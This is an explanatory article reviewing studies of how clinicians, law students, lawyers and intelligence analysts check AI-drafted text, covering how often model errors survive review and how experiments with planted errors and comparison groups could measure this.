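Clinicians discarded most drafts in the first trials of AI replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Stanford in which 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of GPT-4's drafts, with each clinician weighted equally. Of the 9,621 replies for which a draft was available, about 14.5% used it. Clinicians spent as long on their messages as before but reported less mental effort and exhaustion. In another pilot in the review, they used 12% of drafts. In a third, they used 17.5% at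 first and 35.8% in a later follow-up, but sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

A draft can also be recorded as used when the clinician keeps little of its text. At Stanford, a draft counted as used when the clinician clicked a button to start from it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 919 replies by clinicians in the Netherlands, the clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those. The rate of use was therefore 58% of replies if measured by clicks, but about 25% if measured by whether the reply kept more than a tenth of the draft.

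Clinicians who reject four drafts out of five may be choosing by tone or length instead of accuracy. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. A randomised study in Hu and colleagues' review is more encouraging. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, and in examples of their replies they kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance.

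Use was higher in a later Stanford pilot of discharge summaries, published in 2026. For ten weeks in 2025, a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed drafts every day to the 11 doctors on a 24-bed hospital unit. The doctors used AI content in 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that doctors who gave feedback on 100 drafts found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 of the drafts could not have caused harm even if left unedited.

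The doctors whose checking is in question reported these errors themselves, so the error rates include only what they noticed. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers as saying that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but a doctor had to identify an omission to report it. The feedback also covered 40% of the drafts that doctors used but only 7% of those they didn't. If doctors tended to reject the worse drafts, the full set contained more errors than the feedback suggests.

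In one such error, a draft said that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent a different problem. The doctor rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

The doctors also overestimated how much time the drafts saved. They thought each one saved them more than ten minutes, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. Stanford's researchers suggest that checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one. If doctors misjudge their time by that much, their accounts of how carefully they checked are weak evidence too.

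April Liang, a Stanford doctor and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. In one case the draft drew attention to anaemia that she might not otherwise have reported to the patient's regular doctors. But a doctor who has just met a patient is also the least able to spot an error from memory.

Editing also differs greatly from person to person. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in notes drafted by an AI scribe and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed by individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains part of this range, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors. The figures cover only 960 of the 7,545 notes, but the range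 is so wide that draft quality is unlikely to be the only cause.

Heavy editing is just as ambiguous. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* corrected errors and restored missing details, but they also rewrote text to suit their specialty. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. The AI's drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. Telling the AI what to change took the doctors less effort than editing the text directly, but it let in more errors.

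### Estimating edits without an editor

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and inferred how much editing each draft would need. Nobody edited the drafts, which avoided the problem of careless editors. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians and used about 144,000 of them to train models. The three test sets contained 700 messages in total, 100 of them partly synthetic. For 300 of the messages, the clinician's reply had been sent to a real patient, and clinicians wrote the other 400 replies for the study.

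A language model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. If $M$ sentences match, $A$ would have to be added and $D$ would have to be deleted, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$$

The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its instructions described what good replies cover, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in clinicians' edits.

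That reduction is measured against an unusual baseline, the number of edits needed to delete the entire draft, sentence by sentence, and then write the whole reply. In practice, a clinician who dislikes a draft can open a blank reply. Suppose the clinician wants to send four sentences, and the draft has eight, two of which match. Fixing the draft takes six deletions and two additions, or eight edits, while the baseline is twelve. The score is therefore 4/12, or a "reduction" of 33%, even though starting from a blank reply would take only four additions. The draft could still save time, since deleting a sentence is faster than writing one, but the score doesn't measure time.

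The researchers also tested using one clinician's reply as the draft for another. The score was only 0.24, slightly below that of the best AI drafts. It was low because clinicians choose to say different things, not because three-quarters of what they write to patients is wrong. A real clinician would probably accept many sentences from a colleague that they wouldn't have written, so the method probably overestimates how much clinicians would change. It also doesn't measure whether they would be right to accept the rest.

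Its advantage is that clinicians wrote their replies without seeing the AI's draft, so the draft couldn't influence them. Comparing the two can reveal omissions that a light edit would leave in place. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

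Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. This makes sense as a rough goal for developers, but it would be a risky target for a hospital because clinicians could meet it by checking the drafts less.

### How to tell a good draft from weak checking

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations. The table shows what each would look like when reviewers make few edits.

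| Evidence | If the drafts are good | If the checking is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error checks | The drafts contain few errors | The drafts contain errors, and most are still in the finished texts |
| Planted errors | Reviewers correct most of them | Reviewers leave most of them in |
| A human-written comparison draft with the same errors | Reviewers catch as many in the AI text | Reviewers may catch fewer in the AI text |
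| Records of source use | Reviewers open the sources and then leave the text alone | Reviewers leave the text alone without opening the sources |

An independent check needs someone other than the editor to compare the draft with the finished text. SmartBook's analyst both edited and checked the text, and NYU's attending physicians saw only the finished texts. Counting errors before and after review can show that editing works. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

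The most useful texts to check are those that nobody edited. If 20% of all drafts contain an error but only 2% of the unedited ones do, reviewers are good at recognising which drafts to leave alone. If the unedited drafts also have a 20% error rate, the reviewers' decisions to leave them alone were unrelated to accuracy. This comparison needs a fair number of unedited texts, and SmartBook had only 14. Even if a check found no inaccuracies in those 14 summaries, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, about the rate the analyst reported for all the summaries.

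Planted errors are most useful when the drafts are good, because reviewers then have few other errors to catch. Suppose reviewers in two offices each change 5% of the text in ordinary drafts. In test copies with ten planted errors, one office corrects eight and the other corrects two. The first office can take its light editing as a sign that its drafts are accurate, but the second can't, because its reviewers missed most of the planted errors.

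A comparison draft written by a person shows whether weak checking is specific to AI text. The NYU design would show this if the researchers put the same errors into both versions and matched their length. To find out whether the AI label makes people less careful, they would also have to tell a random half of the residents whether each version came from AI or a person. If residents checked both versions poorly, that would point to a lack of time or skill, which removing the AI wouldn't fix.

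Source links like those at NYU could also provide the record of source use if the software logged which links a reviewer opened. The log would be more informative for specific claims than for whole documents, because a reviewer who opens six notes about a patient's blood pressure hasn't checked the dose of an antibiotic.

Sorting edits by purpose would make existing records more useful. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses GPT-4o to split a clinician's changes into separate edits, each with a single reason, and label them with tags such as "factual error" or "omission". A hospital could then see whether its doctors mostly fix facts or mostly adjust style. But GPT-4o has to infer the reasons, and it can't label errors that the doctor missed, because they produce no edits.

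## How model errors are followed into finished work

Every error still in a finished report can mislead its readers, whether the model or the reviewer made it. The propagation rate is the share of the AI draft's errors that survive, so it leaves out any mistakes the reviewer made. A full account adds them:

$$\text{errors in the product} = \text{draft errors left uncorrected} + \text{errors added in editing}$$

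In the running example, Reviewer A's propagation rate is 50% and Reviewer B's is 100%. But A's finished report has three errors, only one fewer than B's four, because A also changed a true claim into a false one.

The propagation rate can be lower than the correction rate suggests, because a reviewer who deletes a false sentence to save space stops the error without correcting it. The propagation rate can also rise while reports get better. Suppose an office's old model made ten errors in a draft and reviewers left in three. The new model makes two, and the reviewers, who have come to expect clean drafts, leave in both. The propagation rate has risen from 30% to 100%, but the finished report has two errors instead of three.

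Researchers have to check every claim in the finished text, including those the reviewer added, against the source documents. A claim that repeats a mistake in those documents doesn't count as an error. Researchers also have to compare the text with the experts' list of essential points to find omissions.

### Why researchers need a group that works without AI

The account shows where a report's errors came from, but not whether the AI made the report better or worse. That depends on how many errors people make when they write the same report without a draft. If they average five, both reviewers did better with AI, including B, who corrected nothing. If they average only one, both did worse. The NYU hospital study included a comparison of this kind. After editing, the AI summaries contained more fabricated content than the doctors' summaries.

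The comparison group should have the same source file and time limit. The checkers shouldn't know which reports began as AI drafts, since they might search those harder. They should report errors as a share of claims, because people with a draft may submit longer reports. Four errors in 40 claims is a lower rate than three in 15.

A comparison group also helps to explain individual errors, because people would make some of them without an AI draft. Suppose the file gives two figures for the trucks that crossed the border, 60 in an early message and 40 in a later correction, and the draft uses the early one. If 80% of people with the draft report 60 trucks, and 30% of people without it do too, the draft accounts for only about 50 of the 80 percentage points.

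### How one error becomes several

A false claim that survives review can become the basis for other claims. In the invented example below, the model gets a number wrong, though the source file contains no early message that could have caused the error.

| Document | Text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | About 40 trucks crossed on Monday, as many as a week earlier. | |
| AI draft | 60 trucks crossed on Monday. | The model gets the number wrong. |
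| Finished report | 60 trucks crossed on Monday, half as many again as a week earlier. | The reviewer keeps the number and adds a comparison. |
| Weekly summary | Cross-border traffic is rising sharply. | A colleague turns the comparison into a trend. |
| Briefing for a minister | Two reports point to a military build-up. | Another analyst counts the report and the summary as separate sources. |

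One wrong number has led to three more false claims. The propagation rate for the finished report doesn't count those claims, so researchers who want to measure the damage have to trace the number's effects through the later documents. Searching for "60" won't be enough, because neither the weekly summary nor the briefing contains it.

The simple account also misclassifies the reviewer's comparison as an error added in editing, although the reviewer did the arithmetic correctly and the mistake came from the model. A better method is to label such claims as derived errors and record which draft error each one depends on. The checker can ask whether each later claim would still be reasonable if the report gave the right number of trucks, and in this example none would be.

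Following errors this way takes much more work than checking one report, and an error may pass through several offices. Published research has the same problem on a larger scale, since later authors sometimes copy references without opening them. Fortune (2026) reports that in one count, the vast majority of papers with invented references contained only one or two, among the several dozen references a study usually cites. A reader could easily miss an invented reference and cite it again.

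### Invented material in law students' work

The best-known controlled evidence on finished legal work comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026). They gave law students six assignments a junior lawyer might get, such as a client email, a legal memo and a non-disclosure agreement. The trial compared OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. Both tools date from 2024.

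Each student completed two assignments with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. According to the trial's registration, Barry and colleagues' *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups and rotated the tools, so that on each assignment one group used o1-preview, one used Vincent and one worked without AI. This keeps a hard assignment from counting against only one tool. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended, so the registration isn't evidence that they chose their measures before collecting the data.

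Reports of the trial give two sample sizes. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) gives the preprint's figure of 127 students. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version. At two assignments per student, that is 254 or 274 assignments for each tool and for work without AI. The difference is too small to change how the results should be read.

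The researchers counted hallucinations, or invented material, in the assignments students submitted. The table uses the preprint's counts, as reported in Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, and shows rates calculated for both sample sizes.

| Condition | Invented items | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| No AI | 4 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.0 to 4.3 |

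The group without AI shows how many such errors students make on their own. They made about as many as the three found in the Vincent assignments, so the trial gives no evidence that Vincent added any. The o1-preview assignments had seven more than the work done without AI, or roughly one extra error for every 35 to 40 assignments.

Even that excess could be due to chance. If o1-preview made no difference and each item was independent, 15 items would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The gap between o1-preview and Vincent is slightly stronger evidence, since a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if one student submitted several of the invented items. vLex, which then owned Vincent, announced in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that the tool hallucinated even less than the students, but the difference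 was one item.

The counts also depend on how the researchers searched, since someone who looks up every citation will find more invented cases than someone who notices only the strange ones. The press release quotes the paper as describing an "unblinded qualitative review" of the submissions. If the counts came from that review, the reviewers knew which tool each student had used and may have checked the AI-assisted work more closely.

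The trial doesn't provide a propagation rate, because it counted errors only in submitted work. The 11 items might be nearly everything that o1-preview invented, or they might be what remained after students removed 50 others. Researchers would have to save each answer the tool gave and check it separately to find out which.

Quality improved much more clearly. LawNext (2025) reports that o1-preview raised overall quality by about 10% to 28% in four of the six assignments, and Vincent by 8% to 15%. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. In the published version, both tools also raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five assignments. Productivity was the quality score divided by the minutes the student reported spending.

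A higher quality score did not necessarily mean fewer errors. Graders who didn't know which tool a student had used scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five scores. If AI raises organisation, clarity and professionalism by one point each and lowers accuracy by one, the average still rises by 0.4. The gains in this trial were mainly in those three qualities, although o1-preview also improved the analysis in three assignments. It raised accuracy when students analysed a single document, a legal complaint, but Law360 reports that Vincent lowered accuracy in one assignment.

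Schwarcz and colleagues received funding from two law firms and their own law schools. OpenAI and vLex gave students free access to the tools but did not fund the study. The results are good evidence that people could produce better legal work with the tools tested without a large increase in invented material, but weak evidence about current tools.

### Carrying AI work into later tasks

In autumn 2025, Schwarcz and three other professors at the University of Minnesota ran a second trial, this time following AI-assisted work into later tasks. About 100 law students took part, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They worked on an unfamiliar problem about restrictions that stay attached to a piece of personal property. A random half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first task. *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, published by Midwest Frontier AI, gives the trial's time limits;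 its author commented on an earlier draft of the paper.

| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

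The students who used Gemini wrote summaries that scored 50% to 70% higher, and they finished sooner. When they later worked without AI, they wrote better memos than the comparison group, and their answers to the questions gave no sign that they understood the material less well. The researchers had predicted that these students would do worse at this stage because they had done less of the thinking themselves.

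In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributed the result to the quality of the students' summaries. When the researchers adjusted for how well students did on the summary, the advantage on the memo disappeared. He took this to mean that Gemini had helped students understand the rule, and that they retained that understanding.

But the students could also consult their summaries while they wrote the memos, so the early-AI group still had text that Gemini had helped to write after the researchers took Gemini away. Some of that group's advantage could come from better notes rather than better understanding. A fairer test would remove the summaries as well, or give both groups the same one.

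A false statement could affect later work in the same way a good summary does. Suppose Gemini invents an exception to the rule and the student keeps it in the summary. An hour later, the student may advise the client to rely on that exception, without using AI and with no obvious reason to check it again. Researchers could measure this by planting a false exception in the summaries and counting how many later memos depend on it.

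In the revision task, students with weaker memos often improved them with Gemini, but those with stronger memos often made them slightly worse. The researchers had expected everyone to improve. Schwarcz speculated that the students were tired after nearly three hours, had only 20 minutes and deferred too much to Gemini, which made careful wording less precise.

The strongest memos might also seem to decline because of regression to the mean. A grade reflects luck as well as quality, and the highest-graded memos include more than their share of lucky ones. If a memo that deserves 70 gets 78 from a generous grader, a second grader would probably give it a lower score even if nobody had changed a word. Weak memos would tend to rise for the same reason, which produces the same pattern that the researchers found.

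All the students revised with Gemini, so the trial could not show how much of the decline was regression to the mean. Having a random half revise alone would have solved this problem. The decline could still be real. Because the students wrote the drafts and the AI helped edit them, researchers could check whether AI errors contributed by counting the claims that were right in a student's memo and wrong or vague after the revision.

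Schwarcz contrasted the result with the trial of o1-preview and Vincent, in which strong students benefited too. In that trial, students used AI throughout an assignment, while here they used it for a few minutes to polish work they had already thought through.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court decisions provide evidence of errors that got past review in real work. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about material that AI invented, which listed 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). People representing themselves were responsible for most of the cases, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 that involved licensed lawyers.

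The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows how one failure to check can lead to others. As told by Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it went through these steps:

1. A passenger sued the airline Avianca for a personal injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim.
2. The passenger's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents.
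3. ChatGPT invented at least six court decisions, complete with quotations and citations, and the lawyers included them in their filing.
4. Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions. The passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions.
5. ChatGPT had written those copies too, and they cited more decisions that didn't exist.

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. When the lawyers tried to support the original errors, they introduced new ones in court, much as the wrong number of trucks led to further false claims. They had also used ChatGPT as evidence for its own earlier answers, although it could not independently confirm them.

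An error can remain in a document after the invented citation supporting it is removed. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 Oregon case in which lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court ruled that the deletions did not correct the filing and called them a cover-up. A researcher who counted only invented citations would have recorded a propagation rate of zero for the revised filing, even though the erroneous claims remained and were harder for a reader to detect without the citations.

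Most cases are harder to trace than *Mata*. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database, 466 of which didn't identify the tool. When courts named one, it was most often ChatGPT, but some entries named research products sold to lawyers. The database can't show which tool is safest, because it doesn't record how many people used each one.

### Why the number of cases gives no error rate

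Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem, because "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". That could be true, but the number of cases can't establish it. If each decision concerns one filing, the number of decisions is roughly

$$\text{decisions} = N \times p \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of AI-assisted filings, $p$ is the share that contain invented material, and $q$ is the chance that a court notices and writes about it in a decision that Charlotin finds. Only the left-hand side is known.

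The database had 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with different rates of invented material in AI-assisted filings. If people made 50,000 such filings that led to decisions in that quarter, and 75% of those with invented material ended up in the database, about 1% of the filings contained invented material. If they made 500,000, the figure falls to 0.1%, but it goes back up to 1% if only 7.5% of the faulty filings ended up in the database.

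The trend in case counts has the same problem. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 and 435 in the second, and the third quarter's total was 19% below the first's. He largely credits better models and tools. This is plausible, and the true improvement could be larger, because AI use seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings grew by 20% between the first and third quarters and courts caught the same share of errors, the error rate would have fallen by about 32%.

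However, the count would also fall if judges grew tired of writing about invented citations or if errors became harder to see. Charlotin adds cases as he finds them, so the totals for recent quarters may rise. A court often rules weeks or months after the filing, so a quarter's cases partly reflect the tools people used earlier.

Researchers could estimate the rate of invented citations directly by drawing a random sample of filings and looking up every citation. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, already offers software that checks citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. A person would then have to check the flagged ones, since a real case may be missing from the database or the lawyer may have mistyped a number. Filings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could serve as the comparison group without AI. Comparing them with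 later filings would show how much more common unfindable citations have become, but researchers would still need to know which filings were AI-assisted to calculate the rate among those.

Even a perfect search for invented cases would miss subtler errors. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest models sometimes relied on court decisions that had been set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. Every citation in such a brief may be real, and checking each claim against the sources could still miss an unnecessary concession, because it isn't a false statement.

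### Judgements that carry over from a draft

A doctor's reply to a patient can be free of factual errors and still reflect the AI's judgement instead of the doctor's. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (*The effect of using a large language model*, *Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) tested how often this happens. In 2023, they asked six cancer doctors to answer messages from simulated patients. The doctors first wrote replies on their own, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages at each stage.

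Other doctors sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Average length of unaided replies | 34 words |
| Average length of AI drafts | 169 words |
| Average length of edited drafts | 160 words |
| Difference in content between drafts and edited drafts | Not detectable (p = 0.81) |
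| Difference in content between unaided replies and edited drafts | Clear (p < 0.0001) |
| Agreement between doctors, unaided (Cohen's kappa) | 0.10 |
| Agreement between doctors, with drafts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.52 |

GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, and more likely to give general education and self-care advice. The drafts kept much the same mix of content after doctors edited them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment of the patient instead of using its wording to express their own.

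Length may explain part of this. A doctor who types 34 words has little room for self-care advice and may be happy to keep it when the AI supplies it. The AI's advice would then add to the doctor's judgement without replacing it. Length is less able to explain the missing instructions to come in, because doctors had included them even in their short replies. Still, the researchers compared how often each category appeared overall, and a p-value of 0.81 means only that they found no difference. Some doctors may have changed important advice without changing those overall frequencies.

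The drafts' most dangerous errors were also about urgency. The doctors considered 58% of the drafts safe and usable without edits, according to Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*. In 11 of their 156 assessments, they judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one, a risk of death. The cause was usually that GPT-4 had misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was, so a list of false medical facts would have left out most of these errors.

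In Sharma and colleagues' study of cataract questions, when doctors could edit the AI's drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The doctor who reviewed it would have told them to wait two weeks, but he left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong". Comparing the texts would show that he kept the sentence, but not that he disagreed with it.

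Carry-over can also make answers better. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the 144 unaided answers as harmful, compared with seven of the 144 directly edited ones. The unaided answers averaged only 90 characters, so some may have been rated lower for leaving out a necessary warning.

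Because people can reasonably disagree about advice like this, researchers can't always score it as right or wrong. They can instead measure how far a draft moves people from what they would have decided without it. The weight-of-advice formula from the jar of beans works for groups if the average from a comparison group replaces each person's first guess:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{average with the draft} - \text{average without it}}{\text{draft's figure} - \text{average without it}}$$

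Suppose that doctors working alone recommend waiting 14 days on average, the draft recommends 7, and doctors who edit the draft recommend 9 on average. The draft moved the average 5 of the 7 days toward its recommendation, a shift of about 0.71. This comparison doesn't require doctors to answer before seeing the draft, but the two groups must be similar, which random assignment makes likely.

The shift can also make a second opinion less reassuring. If two doctors working independently would each miss an urgent case 20% of the time, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if both follow the same draft and it wrongly labels the case routine, the second doctor adds no protection. The rise in kappa from 0.10 to 0.52 in Chen and colleagues' study could therefore mean that patients got more consistent care, or that the doctors had become more likely to make the same mistakes.

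## How a study of intelligence analysts could combine the three measures

Far fewer studies of AI drafts involve intelligence analysts than doctors. One analyst edited SmartBook's summaries for Gangi Reddy and colleagues, and Kramer and colleagues studied security analysts at Google, but neither team planted errors. A German experiment with soldiers had a control group, but it was designed to measure the benefits of AI rather than how much people relied on it.

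### The deepCOM experiment

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested deepCOM, a demonstration tool built by the German company Aleph Alpha, where one of the four authors worked. The tool answers questions about a collection of documents, summarises each document, and labels the people, places and dates in it. The 29 participants were soldiers aged 20 to 33 studying for a master's degree in intelligence. The researchers randomly gave 14 the AI functions and the other 15 the same interface with an ordinary keyword search.

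Everyone worked from the same 50 news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, citing a source for each answer, and five more minutes to judge how likely 19 statements were. The researchers scored them against seven experienced analysts, who worked without AI or a time limit and took nearly four hours on average.

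Nitzl and colleagues' 2024 preprint on the same experiment reports that the AI group averaged 18.2 points on the questions and the control group 11.5. The gain was clearest for questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured, and was not statistically significant for questions that needed a longer explanation. The AI group's probability estimates were also slightly closer to the experts', but its members were no more confident in their judgements.

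Two questions clearly show some of the errors DeepCOM's search made. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was none. The other asked for evidence of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and "nothing" was an acceptable answer. The search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit.

If the results follow the order of the published question list, the AI group still outscored the control group on both questions, but this doesn't show that the soldiers rejected the tool's wrong answers. Both groups did badly on the explosion question, and the air-strike question came near the end, when many in the control group may have run out of time. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers wrote down the tool's answer. Counting them would have given a propagation rate for two natural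 errors, and the same count in the control group would have shown how many people make these mistakes without AI.

### Do analysts catch errors at review points?

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, mostly about using AI to gather and analyse publicly available information, and found none that answers this question. Collecting information was a main subject in 14 of them and human review in only four. More than 20 named invented content as a concern, but only one, a bachelor's thesis, measured how often an open-source intelligence tool produced it. It found a rate of 4% on a private and carefully chosen set of documents.

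One of the reviewed papers proposes checkpoints where an analyst must approve the AI's work before the AI continues, but doesn't test whether analysts would catch errors at them. The closest evidence is an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters, who look for signs of hackers, read real and AI-written reports of cyber threats. They judged the fakes to be true about as often as the real reports. That is worrying, but deciding whether a whole report is genuine is a different task from comparing a draft with its sources.

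Palmieri and colleagues call for studies with at least 30 participants that measure whether analysts spot invented claims, deliberately misleading content and biased framing. One person selected and classified the studies in their review, and the search wasn't exhaustive, so they may have missed a relevant test. But the question also seems open in practice, because a US Air Force intelligence unit asks in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* how anyone could verify that AI summaries meet the standards American analysts must follow.

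### Errors that break the analytic standards

Those standards are a good source of planted errors. The following design is illustrative, and its reports and results are invented.

Analysts receive 12 short reports, about 5,000 words in total, on whether a fictional country's navy is about to close its main port to foreign ships. They also get an AI summary of about 30 claims and have 90 minutes to turn it into a 500-word assessment for a minister. Because the scenario is fictional, analysts can't answer from memory. Nitzl and colleagues used a real attack, so they had to require sources to prevent this.

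The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Each planted error would make an assessment break one of these rules.

| Planted error | Supplied reports | Flawed summary | What the directive asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
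| Changed source description | A customs officer who left the port in March described the navy's plans. | A customs officer at the port described the navy's plans. | A description of what affects a source's credibility, such as access and age |
| Raised confidence level | The coastguard expects a closure. It has low confidence in this judgement. | The coastguard expects a closure. It has high confidence in this judgement. | An explanation of how uncertain a judgement is, and why |
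| Merged pair of sources | A dock worker saw crates arrive. A driver who had never been to the port said that the navy was storing mines there. | A dock worker saw crates of mines arrive. | Identification of the sources behind each judgement |
| Dropped dissent | The coastguard expects a closure. The trade ministry does not. | The coastguard expects a closure. | Notice of significant disagreements, such as those between agencies |

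The flawed summary contains six errors: two changed source descriptions, two raised confidence levels, one merged pair and one dropped dissent. The dropped dissent is an omission, so researchers should report it separately from the five false claims.

These errors are small changes to the text, but they could change a minister's decision. After the merger, for instance, the minister would think someone had seen the mines, when the only evidence for them is a rumour.

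The confidence error needs careful wording. The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and an event can be likely even when the evidence is thin. The directive also forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. If a planted sentence broke that rule, an experienced analyst might notice it without opening the reports, and the test would no longer measure whether analysts check the text against them.

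### Why the errors concern the reports and not the forecast

A marker can check whether an analyst correctly identified the coastguard's stated confidence as low or high, because it is written in the reports. But two good analysts can read the same 12 reports and disagree about whether the navy will close the port, and a marker who called one of them wrong would only be adding a third opinion.

The deepCOM experiment shows why judgements are hard to score. It used the seven experts' average as the right answer for each probability, so a soldier who disagreed with them scored worse even if the soldier's estimate was better. Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge that the AI group may have outperformed the experts in ways the experiment couldn't measure.

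An analyst who has read everything may have good reasons to be highly confident of a closure, even though the coastguard had little confidence in one. Markers should therefore count it as an error if the assessment misstates the coastguard's confidence, but not if the analyst's own confidence differs from it.

Researchers can measure how the errors affect the forecast without deciding which analysts are right. After submitting the assessment, every analyst estimates the probability that the navy will close the port within a month. If the average estimate is 60% among analysts who had a clean summary and 75% among those who had the flawed one, the errors raised the average by about 15 percentage points.

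The length limit could also distort the results, because an analyst might cut the description of the customs officer to save space without noticing that it was false. To make this less likely, researchers can ask analysts for a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, which the directive strongly encourages. This gives analysts a reason to keep the source descriptions and check them.

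### Four groups and what each comparison isolates

Researchers randomly assign the analysts to four groups, all of which receive the 12 reports:

- The flawed-AI group gets the summary with six errors and a label saying that AI wrote it.
- The clean-AI group gets the same summary and label, but without the errors.
- The colleague group gets the flawed summary with a label saying that another analyst wrote it.
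- The no-draft group gets only the reports.

| Comparison | What differs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed AI and clean AI | The six errors | How far the errors change the finished assessment |
| Flawed AI and colleague | The label | Whether analysts check AI work less carefully than a colleague's |
| Flawed AI and no draft | A summary with errors | Whether analysts would have made the same mistakes anyway |
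| Clean AI and no draft | A summary without errors | How much time and accuracy a good draft adds |

The clean summary also serves as the control described earlier, because it shows how many analysts edit the same sentences when they are true.

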